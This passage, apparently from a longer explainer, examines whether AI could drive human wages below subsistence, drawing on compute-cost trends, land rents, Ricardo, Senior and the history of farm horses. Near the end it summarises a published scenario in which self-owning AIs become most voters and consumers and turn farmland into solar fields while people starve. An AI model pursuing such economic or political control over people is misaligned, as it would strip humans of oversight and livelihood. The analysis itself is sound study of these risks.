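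The example is a poor guide to how long it would take to have enough compute to replace the physical work. It treats an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as the total for a year, which makes compute about 32 million times too scarce. It also assumes that compute grows by 22% a year, whereas Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI compute capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. However, Bara's economy has only about 500,000 full-time workers to replace, which makes the estimate too short. With 500 million workers and the first two figures corrected, there would be enough compute in a little over eight years. This isn't a forecast, since the growth might slow and companies would also have to build the robots. But it shows that a large α gives little protection when compute is growing this fast.

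An infinite α is less plausible for most jobs. Robots already weld car bodies and move goods around warehouses, so α is finite for at least some physical work. Bara estimates that handling objects and navigating take 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15. One robot might therefore need anywhere from one chip to a thousand, and at the high end, using one to replace a plumber would be very expensive.

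### How fast AI work is getting cheaper

In the doctor example, *p* depends on what a unit of compute costs and how many units an appointment takes. Even if chips stay scarce, *p* can fall because better software needs less compute to do the same job.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured both effects together. It tracked the cost of using the cheapest AI that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, that cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

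If the price of an AI appointment fell as quickly, it would go from $500 to about $38 in a year. Even if five of the human doctor's appointments could replace one AI appointment, the most she could charge for each would go from $100 to under $8.

There are reasons to expect a slower fall. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a particular score drops 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary a lot from test to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another.

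The prices customers pay have fallen much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 AI models. The price of a given model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52% a year. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models produce long reasoning before they answer, and the extra text canceled out the lower price per word. The quality-adjusted rate changed considerably when Zhu left out tests whose questions might have leaked into training data.

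The studies may disagree partly because they track different things. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest AI that can reach a fixed score, while Zhu covers the whole market, where many customers pay for more capable models. The cheapest adequate AI matters more for the limit on a person's wage, because an employer has no reason to pay extra for ability the job doesn't need.

Exam questions still only partly measure whether an AI can do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A cheap answer doesn't lower the accountant's wage much if the AI can't yet do the rest of her job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI's effect on pay depends on how easily firms can measure the result of a task. When measurement is easy, AI can learn to do the task, and pay for it falls toward the cost of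 compute. Pay for tasks that are hard to measure rises with the economy, but it can collapse as soon as somebody finds a way to measure them.

Thompson and colleagues think the transition could also be slow because AI may be able to do a task long before it is cheaper than a person. They cite an analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do, such as visual inspection. For many of these jobs, human labor would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The 13-fold annual fall that Roodman and Bye measured would shorten that wait a great deal, but it is a fall in the cost of answering questions. A factory that installs a vision system also has to pay for cameras and engineers.

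### Limits on chips and power

Chips are scarce now, as Smith's argument requires. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Its earlier analysis looked at which parts limited production in 2025. AI chips need processors made with the most advanced methods, stacks of very fast memory, and special packaging to join the two. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of the memory and the packaging, but only about 12% of the world's supply of advanced processors.

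This supports Smith in the short run. Nobody could have doubled the output of AI chips in 2025 by offering more money for processors, because there was almost no spare memory or packaging to go with them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

But these shortages don't look permanent. According to the estimates Epoch AI used, packaging capacity more than quadrupled, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Manufacturers could also divert more processors to AI, since most of the advanced ones went to other uses.

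Better chips alone might not keep compute growing at this rate. Thompson and colleagues point out that the performance of ordinary processors per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. They expect graphics chips, which run most AI, to reach the same physical limits. Once chips and algorithms stop improving, compute can grow only as fast as spending on it. The price of compute and the limit it sets on human pay would then stop falling.

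So far, algorithms have contributed more to improvement than hardware has. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms helped language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware gave a 45-fold gain. A legal limit on data centers wouldn't stop algorithms from improving. The same number of chips could do the work of more and more people, so even a strict limit on compute might not keep *p* high.

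Electricity is a different sort of limit, because people need it too. Its price alone is unlikely to restrain AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if electricity made up all of the operating expenses, doubling its price would add only $0.9 billion a year. The owner would probably pay the higher price, but a family on the same grid might not be able to.

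## Comparing a person's earnings with the cost of keeping a person alive

That family would be short of electricity because somebody else could pay more for it. Suppose the food, power, land and care that keep one person alive for a day would sell for $20 to the next-highest bidder, and the most valuable work she can do in a day is worth $16. She can get a job, but keeping her alive costs $4 a day more than she earns. Human labor passes this "subsistence test" only if it is worth at least as much as the best alternative use of what the person consumes.

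Shop prices already reflect the alternative use. A farmer who could lease his field to a data center for $5,000 a year will grow potatoes there only if they earn him at least that much after his other costs. Buyers therefore have to pay enough for potatoes to match that offer. So we can usually apply the test by comparing wages with bills, including the bills of people who can't work. If the worker above is raising a child who costs as much as she does, her day's work has to be worth $40.

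A person can fail the test and still have a job and enough to eat. A retired translator whose pension covers her living costs might translate letters for $1 an hour, and an AI could gain by hiring her because it pays only for the translations. The test matters most when wages are a worker's only income, or when the employer also has to feed its workers, as Newman's planetary overlord would.

### Why a job might not pay for food

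Betty's $5 fee showed that a person can have a comparative advantage and still not earn enough to live on. Charles Dillon makes the same point about AI, as does a commenter on an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok.

Tabarrok, who argues that human labor will keep its value, accepts this. He says his view is "not a mathematical deduction" but that history supports it. For at least 200 years, he writes, workers have received 50–60% of all income, although machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. When farm machinery made food cheaper, for example, families spent the savings on clothes and cars, which created jobs for other workers. This is good evidence about machines that needed people to build and run them, but weaker evidence about AI that doesn't need people for either task.

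*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that there might be far fewer jobs. One reader replied that even if people earned less, the things they buy should get cheaper too, so the outcome depends on whether prices or wages fall faster.

A person's earnings should be compared with the cost of keeping that person alive, which can rise even as other prices fall. AI could make legal advice and medical diagnosis almost free while making housing and food more expensive. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* explains that if people discover valuable new uses for land and energy, the price of both goes up, and a worker whose productivity grows more slowly than those prices has in effect taken a pay cut.

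### Losing the option to live without trade

In the hotdog example, Sylvania could always refuse to trade and feed itself in 50 hours because, as a country, it had its own fields and kitchens. Most people don't have these, so they couldn't feed themselves without trading.

Suppose a Sylvanian baker makes 20 buns a day in a bakery that she rents for 5 of them, and lives on the other 15. Freedonia, now a thousand times faster, offers her landlord 500 buns a day for the site, and he accepts. Sylvania's income from the site has gone from 20 buns a day to 500, so the country has gained from the trade, as Ricardo's theorem implies. But the baker has lost her whole income. She can bake as well as ever, but she has nowhere to do it, and Freedonia can outbid her for the next bakery too.

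Restrepo's AI-free zone would also have to compete for sites, but he expects limited damage, partly because AI would help people produce more energy and make more land usable. Such an increase in supply is more plausible for energy than for land in places where people already live.

In the Noahpinion post, Smith gives two examples of markets sending resources to rich people far away when local people needed them. Farming businesses use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for export probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

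### Ricardo changes his mind about machinery

Ricardo himself came to think that machines could impoverish workers. In 1821, he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he withdrew his earlier view that labor-saving machines were good for everybody. He had assumed that whatever raised the income of landlords and capitalists would also raise the country's total output, on which workers depend. He now thought that landlords' and capitalists' income could rise while total output fell.

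Ricardo imagines a capitalist with £20,000 who grows food and makes other necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and spends the other £13,000 on wages. Each year, his workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other goods, which replaces the wages and leaves him £2,000 in profit.

One year, he has half the men build a machine. It is worth £7,500, and the other half produce £7,500 worth of food and goods, so he is as rich as before. But after he takes his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left for next year's wages. The machine and the smaller workforce then need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover those wages and the same profit, so he has no reason to care that output has halved. Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

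Ricardo's other example is closer to the case of AI. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that the food he gives fifty of them could feed horses instead. If the horses would bring him a greater return, even after interest on their purchase price, he will replace the fifty men with horses. Ricardo thought the men would be worse off unless the farmer's income grew enough to employ them as well as the horses.

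In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the Oxford economist Nassau Senior dismissed the danger from ordinary machines. He argued that owners mostly paid for them out of profits, and he didn't believe they had reduced a country's output in any recorded case. But he accepted the example of the horses and added numbers to it.

Senior's farmer has 20 men, who grow enough food for themselves and for six others who make things for him. Five horses could do the work of ten men while eating as much as eight. If he buys the horses, the farm still produces enough food for 26 men, but the horses eat enough for eight, leaving food for 18 men. Ten men work on the farm and eight make things for the farmer, two more than before, while eight people lose their livelihoods.

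Senior wrote that this was happening in Ireland at the time. Fifty families might live on 500 acres and produce almost nothing beyond their own food. The owner could turn the land into one farm with ten families and ten horses, which would feed only 30 families but pay him more rent. Landowners had once preferred having more people to collecting more rent. Cameron of Lochiel, a Scottish chief whose land brought in no more than £500 a year, took 800 of his tenants' men to war in 1745. Once landowners wanted money more than followers, many tenants no longer brought in as much as they cost. Senior believed such changes were always beneficial in the end because output eventually recovered, but he admitted that they caused misery first.

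According to Senior, a machine of this kind does harm when it consumes more of what workers would have consumed than it produces. By that standard, AI is more like the horses than a spinning machine, because data centers use energy and land that people could use. But if AI helps farmers and power companies increase their output by more than it uses, people could end up with more to eat.

Ricardo didn't want governments to discourage machinery. He thought cheaper goods would help capitalists save more, and that they would use the savings to hire more workers. If they took their money abroad instead, workers at home would get nothing from it. Money invested at home would always create some jobs, because "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". He has been largely right for the last two centuries. But if AI can build and run the machines, capitalists can spend their savings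 on more AI without having to hire anyone.

### When AI workers multiply but land doesn't

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how a fixed supply of land could lower wages. He uses a standard formula for the output of an economy:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

Here *L* is labor, *K* is equipment and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1, so doubling the labor, equipment and land doubles output.

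If AI can do every job, AI workers count as labor. Suppose they make the labor supply a thousand times larger and investors increase the amount of equipment by the same factor, but the amount of land stays the same. The formula implies that wages are multiplied by 1,000^(−*c*), where *c* is landowners' share of all income. If that share is 5%, wages fall by 29%. Technology that raised output by 41% would cancel the fall.

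A fall of 29% is modest for such an enormous change. The economist Philip Trammell likewise thinks this effect is weak, because payments for natural resources make up a small share of output today. He finds that full automation reliably lowers wages only if AI is a close enough substitute for people and some other resource can't grow along with it. (Wages could also fall if investors found it more profitable to buy machines that work alone than tools for people to use. A driver without a truck earns very little.)

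Trammell also replies to the common worry that nobody will pay a decent wage once a robot can do the same work for the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that if a kilowatt-hour can do that much, it will be very valuable, and the owner of the power station will earn a lot from it. This needn't reduce anybody's wage. But workers also buy electricity, so a higher price makes them worse off even if their pay stays the same.

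Land has the same problem, and it could be serious. Under the formula, wages fall by 29% while the rent on a hectare rises about 700-fold, so a day's pay rents only about a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't help, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion.

Suppose a hectare grows enough wheat for 16 people and rents for $400 a year. Each person's share of the rent is $25, which is an hour's pay for someone earning $25 an hour. With a thousand times as much labor in the economy, that share would cost 1,000 hours' pay, or about half a year of full-time work, not counting the cost of seed or an oven. Trammell could therefore be right that average wages would barely fall, even as people who own no land struggled to afford bread.

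People would be better off if technology let a hectare feed many more of them. The formula also assumes that landowners' share of income never changes. That share could shrink if AIs need very little land, but it will grow if nothing can easily replace land, and wages will then fall faster. Korinek (2021) expects the owners of land and energy to receive the gains in the long run, since land and energy are the main things nobody can make more of.

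Barnett doesn't expect wages to fall right away, because AI might speed up innovation enough to keep raising them for many years. But he thinks innovation must eventually slow down. Even if productivity grew by only 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

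He also explains why wages might not recover. Before the Industrial Revolution, if pay fell below what people needed to live, some starved, labor became scarcer, and pay rose again. If AI can do the same work, those deaths don't make labor scarcer, and wages can keep falling until they reach the cost of running an AI.

### Food and electricity

An adult's body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2,100 kilocalories a day. At that rate, eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, or 7,000 terawatt-hours a year. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 by 2030. Human bodies would still use seven times as much. If data centers' electricity use kept growing at the same rate, about 16% a year, they would use as much energy as human bodies around 2043.

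A worker's body uses 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, including while she sleeps. An AI that drew the same power would need only 0.8 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour shift. If energy were the only cost, keeping her alive would cost less than running an AI only if the AI needed more than 300 watts to do her job in the same eight hours. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so people still compare quite well with some of today's hardware. Barnett expects AI to do better than people in this comparison eventually, even if its hardware is no more efficient than a brain, because AI doesn't get tired or distracted.

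Food energy and electricity are only loosely comparable, however, because neither can replace the other. Most of the energy in food comes from sunlight falling on fields, so it doesn't reduce the supply of electricity. But people need far more than 100 watts once we count fertilizer, tractors, cooking and heating. Food is also much more expensive than electricity per unit of energy. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity with the same energy as a day's food costs 24 cents.

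People and data centers compete in the markets for things they both need. They buy electricity from the same grids. Gas that fuels a power station could have gone to a fertilizer factory, and water that cools servers could have irrigated crops. They also compete for land, which goes to whoever can pay more rent. In a sunny place, a hectare of solar panels might supply an average of 100 kilowatts, enough for perhaps 70 AI chips and their cooling. The same hectare could grow wheat for about 16 people.

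So far, data centers use little land. The blogger Andy Masley points out that Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's data center capacity, but data centers take up only 3% of Loudoun County, which has more of them than anywhere else. Masley, quoted by Willison (2026), adds that between 2000 and 2024 American farmers sold 77 times as much land as data centers will occupy in 2028, and still grew more food than ever. But data center companies can already outbid farmers for a field. Masley describes a Loudoun farmer who sold one of them a hay field for ten times its value as farmland.

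Solar panels would add only a little to this at first. Supplying all 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 from panels like those above would take about 1.1 million hectares, an area equal to less than 0.1% of the world's cropland. At 16% growth a year, data centers wouldn't need an area equal to 10% of that cropland until the 2060s, and companies could put many of the panels in deserts. For now, AI is much more likely to raise people's electricity bills than food prices.

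### Living on something other than wages

Low wages need not make people poor if they have another income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much richer. Their company, Mechanize, wants to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in this being true, but the argument is serious. Many families already own a house or retirement savings. If AI makes the economy vastly richer, even a small investment could be enough to live on.

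Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. In the future they imagine, every human is like a Qatari citizen and AIs do the migrants' work. Qatar does show that people can live very well on other people's labor. But the citizens have this income because they control the state, and the migrants mostly can't claim the benefits.

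Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people who own almost nothing might starve, though they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. Only about a sixth of the world's people live in rich countries. A country with no AI companies and little valuable land might have nothing to tax once its workers lost their wages.

Where governments can tax AI, they should have plenty of money to support people. Giving everyone on Earth $10 a day would cost about $29 trillion a year. If world output grew tenfold, which Barnett and colleagues call a very conservative estimate for full automation, this would be less than 3% of it. But the payments would have to rise with the price of food and housing, because in Barnett's formula rents grow as fast as output. Restrepo suggests sharing the income another way, by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and paying the returns to everybody.

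It is less certain that governments would do this. Barnett and colleagues point out that social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of output in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% today, even though rich people presumably wanted to stop it. This is encouraging, but those governments needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that got its money and army from AI would not. Lochiel's successors similarly stopped supporting their tenants when they no longer needed an army.

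People might also earn a living from work that customers want a human to do, such as sport. Smith suggests that in a society with an income of $10 million per person, nobody would hesitate to pay $300 for a haircut. Ricardo made a similar argument in 1821, writing that workers should want the rich to spend their money on servants rather than on fine clothes and furniture.

Senior disagreed. He thought workers needed food, clothing and fuel rather than employment, and that turning a craftsman into a footman produced no more of these. His objection also applies to barbers. If data centers have taken over farmland, a barber with rich customers can outbid other people for the remaining food, but his work doesn't increase the supply.

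The number of these jobs also depends on how many people own the AI. If a million owners each get a haircut every month, they need 12 million haircuts a year. A barber who gives six a day can do about 1,500 a year, so the owners would employ only 8,000 barbers. If everyone owned a share of AI, there would be far more work for barbers, but they would need the work less because they would own shares too.

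Smith's proposed limits on data centers directly address the supply of land and energy. He considers losing them a greater economic danger than losing jobs, and he wants laws to prevent it, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

A limit like this would help people meet the subsistence test by keeping food and electricity cheaper and by keeping compute scarce, which supports wages. Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* favors limits in the long run, but warns that bans now would cut off the main source of American growth, put many people out of work and shrink their retirement savings. Many families own a share of AI through those savings, so a strict limit would weaken that form of protection in order to support wages and keep necessities cheaper.

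### If AIs own themselves

An AI that owned itself would keep its earnings, so people would no longer receive dividends from its work. They could still charge it rent for their land, water and mines, as long as it respected their property rights. The rent might be enormous, but people with no property to rent out, including those who had already sold theirs, would receive none of it.

A government could tax AIs as it taxes people, if it could still make them pay. Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the wealth because rich people have little control over elections. But AIs might have a great deal of control if they could vote, since they could outnumber everyone else.

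*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how this could go wrong without anyone intending it. In one scenario, robots gain legal rights, earn their own money, and become most of the world's consumers and voters. In more and more places, farming then becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels for machines. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left, and most of them starve. The scenario is not a forecast, but it illustrates why votes matter, since people with enough of them can keep farms open even when solar panels would be more profitable.

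Work that customers want a human to do would also be a weaker protection. In UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek describes a possible economy run by machines for machines, which wouldn't need humans. AIs wouldn't buy haircuts, for example. Barbers and teachers could still sell their services to one another, but they would need food, so someone among them would have to own a farm.

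Limits on data centers would protect tenants as well as landowners, because AIs couldn't outbid people for land and energy they weren't legally allowed to use. But the limits would be hard to enforce if the government depended on AIs for tax revenue and policing.

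## Checking the comparison with horses

In Ricardo's and Senior's examples, a farmer dismisses some of his men because horses bring him a greater return on the same food. About a century later, farmers made a similar calculation about their horses, and most of them disappeared from farms. This is a well-documented case of workers failing the subsistence test, which a worker passes if its labor is worth at least as much as its keep. Horses received no wages, so a horse's "earnings" here are the value of its work to its owner.

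### A century of growth before the collapse

People predicted that horses would be replaced long before it happened. A paper by Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compares horses with humans in a world dominated by AI. He mentions early forecasts that canals, railways and even bicycles would replace horses.

The forecasters were right about some jobs. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 competition from the railway had left only one. But the trains brought far more freight and passengers to the stations, and horses had to take them the rest of the way. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

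The same happened in the United States. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced the stagecoach.

The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do the short trips and the farm work too. Olmstead and Rhode found in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By then horses were already disappearing from cities and mines, and the land needed to feed all the country's horses and mules had peaked in 1915. In the table, the tractor figures and the 1960 animal count come from Olmstead and Rhode, and the earlier animal counts come from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the Department of Agriculture.

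| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 47% | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 72% (in 1959) | 97% |

In Britain, the decline started earlier. The economic historian Gregory Clark (2006), in *A Farewell to Alms*, writes that about a million horses worked there in the early 1800s. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. (The later figures seem to cover all of Great Britain, where a census counted 1,875,215 horses in 1924 and 1,246,048 in 1934, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935).)

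Clark points out that all these horses could have kept their jobs at some wage. But "that wage was so low that it did not pay their feed", and it certainly didn't pay for breeding more horses.

### Why cheaper feed didn't save the horse

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* shows how this could happen to a worker with a comparative advantage. Suppose a horse can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but each acre it plows means 10 fewer ton-miles of hauling, compared with only 5 fewer for the horse. A farmer with three acres to plow should therefore leave one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

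Suppose hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, and a horse costs 80 cents a day to keep, half of it for feed. Because the horse does the plowing, the farmer can earn an extra $1 a day from hauling, so he gains 20 cents a day by keeping it. If tractors and trucks then cut the price of hauling in half, the horse brings in only 50 cents a day. Even if the price of feed also halves, the horse costs 60 cents a day, so the farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it, although its comparative advantage hasn't changed.

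Feed did get cheaper. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because of tractors. A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. At the peak in 1915, American horses and mules needed 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 they needed 5 million, and farmers had also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that farm horses and mules once used. Farmers used the freed land to raise food for people, which helped push down the price of crops, including feed.

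Horses also got cheaper, and after inflation a mature horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Some California tractor dealers took horses as trade-ins and shipped them to the South. In one group of southern states, horse prices had halved since 1920, although only 1.3% of farms there had a tractor. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that tractors made horses more competitive in the short run, which helps explain why farmers used both for decades.

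Lowenstein attributes the collapse to the opportunity cost of the land that grew the feed. He says people like horses, but not enough to give up so much land for them forever. This is true, but feed was getting cheaper, so growing competition for land can't be the main reason horses stopped being worth their keep. The value of their work must have fallen faster than the cost of keeping them. People could fail the subsistence test in the same way, even if AI made food cheaper.

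When a reader raised this puzzle, *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggested that horses were replaced because of the costs that tractors didn't reduce, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Olmstead and Rhode's figures support the last of these. The Department of Agriculture estimated that in 1944, tractors saved farmers 940 million hours of field work compared with the years around 1920. They also saved 760 million hours of caring for animals, or 45% of the total time saved. Farmers still spent 792 million hours that year looking after horses and mules, about 63 hours for each animal, and cheaper hay didn't reduce that time.

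A horse also has to eat on days when it doesn't work, while an idle tractor burns no fuel. Csorba found that in 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still used work animals used them on fewer than 10 days in the year.

But the cost of raising a new horse mattered first. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing a colt. They call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which economists use to judge whether new equipment is worth building. When the ratio is below one, a breeder loses money on every colt, even if grown horses still earn more than their feed costs. A lasting 10% fall in the ratio led breeders to produce roughly 7–9% fewer colts relative to the number of horses.

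According to a 1931 government report, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. The average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. In the mid-1920s, horses still supplied most of the pulling power on farms, but in most years they made up only 15–30% of the power farmers added.

Anyone who judged the horse's prospects in 1925 by counting horses at work would have been too optimistic. For human workers, a similar early sign might be that employers stop training beginners while experienced staff keep their jobs. The comparison with breeding otherwise fails, because parents don't have children in order to sell them. If wages no longer covered the cost of raising a child, many families would still have children and be poor.

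### Leontief's forecast

The Nobel Prize-winning economist Wassily Leontief expected machines to displace workers as they had displaced horses. He made the comparison in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) and gave a fuller version in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The blog Fabius Maximus reprinted the chapter in 2015.

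Leontief argued that the machines of the Industrial Revolution had replaced muscle but needed people to control them, so the demand for labor grew and wages rose. Computers, he argued, were starting to replace the mental work as well. He thought a machine could in principle replace any worker who followed specific instructions. He compared assuming that a displaced worker must be able to find a job in another industry to assuming that a displaced horse must have had some other productive use.

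Leontief also explained why accepting lower pay wouldn't save workers for long. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats, but horses need a certain amount to live, while tractors keep improving. Wages likewise can't fall below a certain level, and Leontief saw no limit to how efficient machines could become.

He didn't think mass poverty was inevitable. He joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress might have paid to put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. For people, he proposed shorter working hours and payments to supplement wages.

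When Leontief wrote, the forecast looked plausible. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) notes that American unemployment was above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, and that Leontief thought each business cycle was leaving it higher than the last. But unemployment was at or below 5.5% during parts of the next three decades, and in 2019 it reached its lowest level since the 1960s. Adjusted for inflation, median wages haven't fallen, though *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that they haven't risen much above their 1979 level either. Inequality has grown, as Leontief feared.

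So Leontief was wrong about the decades that followed. His error is good evidence against expecting every new machine to cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about the effects of a machine that can do everything. A forecaster who predicted the decline of horses when the railways came would have been wrong for the rest of the nineteenth century. Even in 1915, a booklet selling tractors to farmers said that "some horses will always have to be kept".

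Clark explains that unskilled people did much better than horses because they could also offer dexterity and an understanding of other people. English building craftsmen earned about twice as much as laborers in the 1200s, but only about 25% more by the time he was writing. Machines had taken over threshing, which once used up to a quarter of all farm labor, and then reaping and mowing. But restaurants still needed someone to put the burger in the bun, and shops needed someone customers would like dealing with.

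Clark didn't expect this to last forever. He warned that the past is no guide, because cheaper computing could eventually make these abilities worthless too and leave some people dependent on charity. He wrote this in 2006, when computers could barely hold a conversation. They are now fluent, so social skills protect workers less than they did then.

### Are people better placed than horses?

Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that humans will avoid the horses' fate for reasons that don't depend on AI being worse than us at something. His first reason is that AI is a less perfect substitute for a person than an engine was for a horse.

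Tabarrok calls something a perfect substitute if it replaces the same number of workers in every job. Alice and Betty had nothing to gain from trade in that case. He thinks engines came close to being perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything horses did. But AI might replace 1,000 programmers and only two economists.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for another, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 for workers with and without a college degree. He argues that if even two groups of people are such imperfect substitutes, people and AIs must be too, so more AI would let people specialize and produce more. He accepts that people's wages could still fall if the prices of what they make fall faster than their output grows.

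Even if AI became better than people at every task, its advantage could still be larger at some tasks than at others. But in the plowing example, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at one job and ten times as good at the other, and the farmer still gets rid of the horse.

Tabarrok's account of engines also leaves out their early years. The first gasoline tractors were huge and could plow but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. A tractor that could weed this way went on sale in 1924, and rubber tires, which made tractors good at hauling, followed in 1932. Olmstead and Rhode found that it took until the early 1940s for most farms to have no job left that required a horse. Engines were poor substitutes for horses at first and became close ones through a long series of improvements, so the gaps in AI's abilities today are a poor guide to how large they will be in twenty years.

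Horses may also have become less useful as people rebuilt the world for machines. One reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* pointed out that supermarkets have nowhere to tie up a horse. He added that a job that is mostly communicating with colleagues would get harder for any human, however capable, if 99% of those colleagues were AIs.

Tabarrok thinks technological progress is probably the most important of the forces that will raise wages. People can use new technology and equipment, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Farmers still make a living even though food is cheap, because machines let each of them grow much more. He expects people to move up in the same way, perhaps until everyone runs a company staffed by AIs.

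This is a real difference for as long as the machines need drivers. If AI can do every task, it can drive the tractor and run the company too. An investor then has to choose between buying tools for people and buying machines that work alone. In the comments, the author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a model of this choice:

*Y* = *H* × *L*^*a* × *K*^(1−*a*) + *R* × *M*

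The first part is what people produce, where *L* is their labor, *K* is the equipment they use, and *H* is how productive they are with it. The second part is what machines produce alone, where *M* is the number of machines and *R* is how productive each one is. Investors divide their money between *K* and *M* so that the last dollar earns the same return in each. As *R* rises, they put less into *K*, and people have less equipment to work with.

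If *a* is two-thirds, a common assumption, wages hold steady only if *H* grows a third as fast as *R*. Suppose *H* grows by 2% a year and *R* by 10%. Wages then fall by about 2% a year, and halve in less than 40 years, even though the technology people use keeps improving. The model makes the harsh assumption that a person without equipment produces nothing. But it shows that being able to use tools isn't enough to keep people's wages from falling if investors can earn more by buying something else.

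Horses went through something similar. They couldn't drive, but they benefited from technology for a long time. A horse pulling a boat from a towpath can move about 50 times as much cargo as one pulling a cart, and breeders produced stronger animals. But then manufacturers started designing farm equipment for tractors. By 1956, a horse-drawn planter covered an average of 16 acres a year, compared with 70 for one pulled by a tractor.

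The last main difference Tabarrok gives between humans and horses is that humans own the AIs. The profits will go to people, who will spend much of them on whatever machines haven't made cheap, such as health care and restaurant meals. The money people saved by using tractors went mostly to things horses couldn't provide.

Ownership can make people rich even if their labor earns little, as Leontief recognized. He described an Iowa farm family who once worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses. Fifty years later, their work was worth no more in total, but they lived much better on the income from their machinery. Conversable Economist points out that this example omits the family's neighbors, about 90% of whom left farming over the same period and had to find other work.

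Human ownership of AI supports people's wages less reliably than their incomes. If AI can do every task, its owners will hire a person only when she is cheaper or when they want a human for the job. Similarly, people still use horses for racing and pony rides because they want a horse. The United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, almost all for recreation, compared with about five times as many on farms in 1918. Tabarrok's argument about how humans will spend an AI's profits doesn't apply if the AI owns itself.

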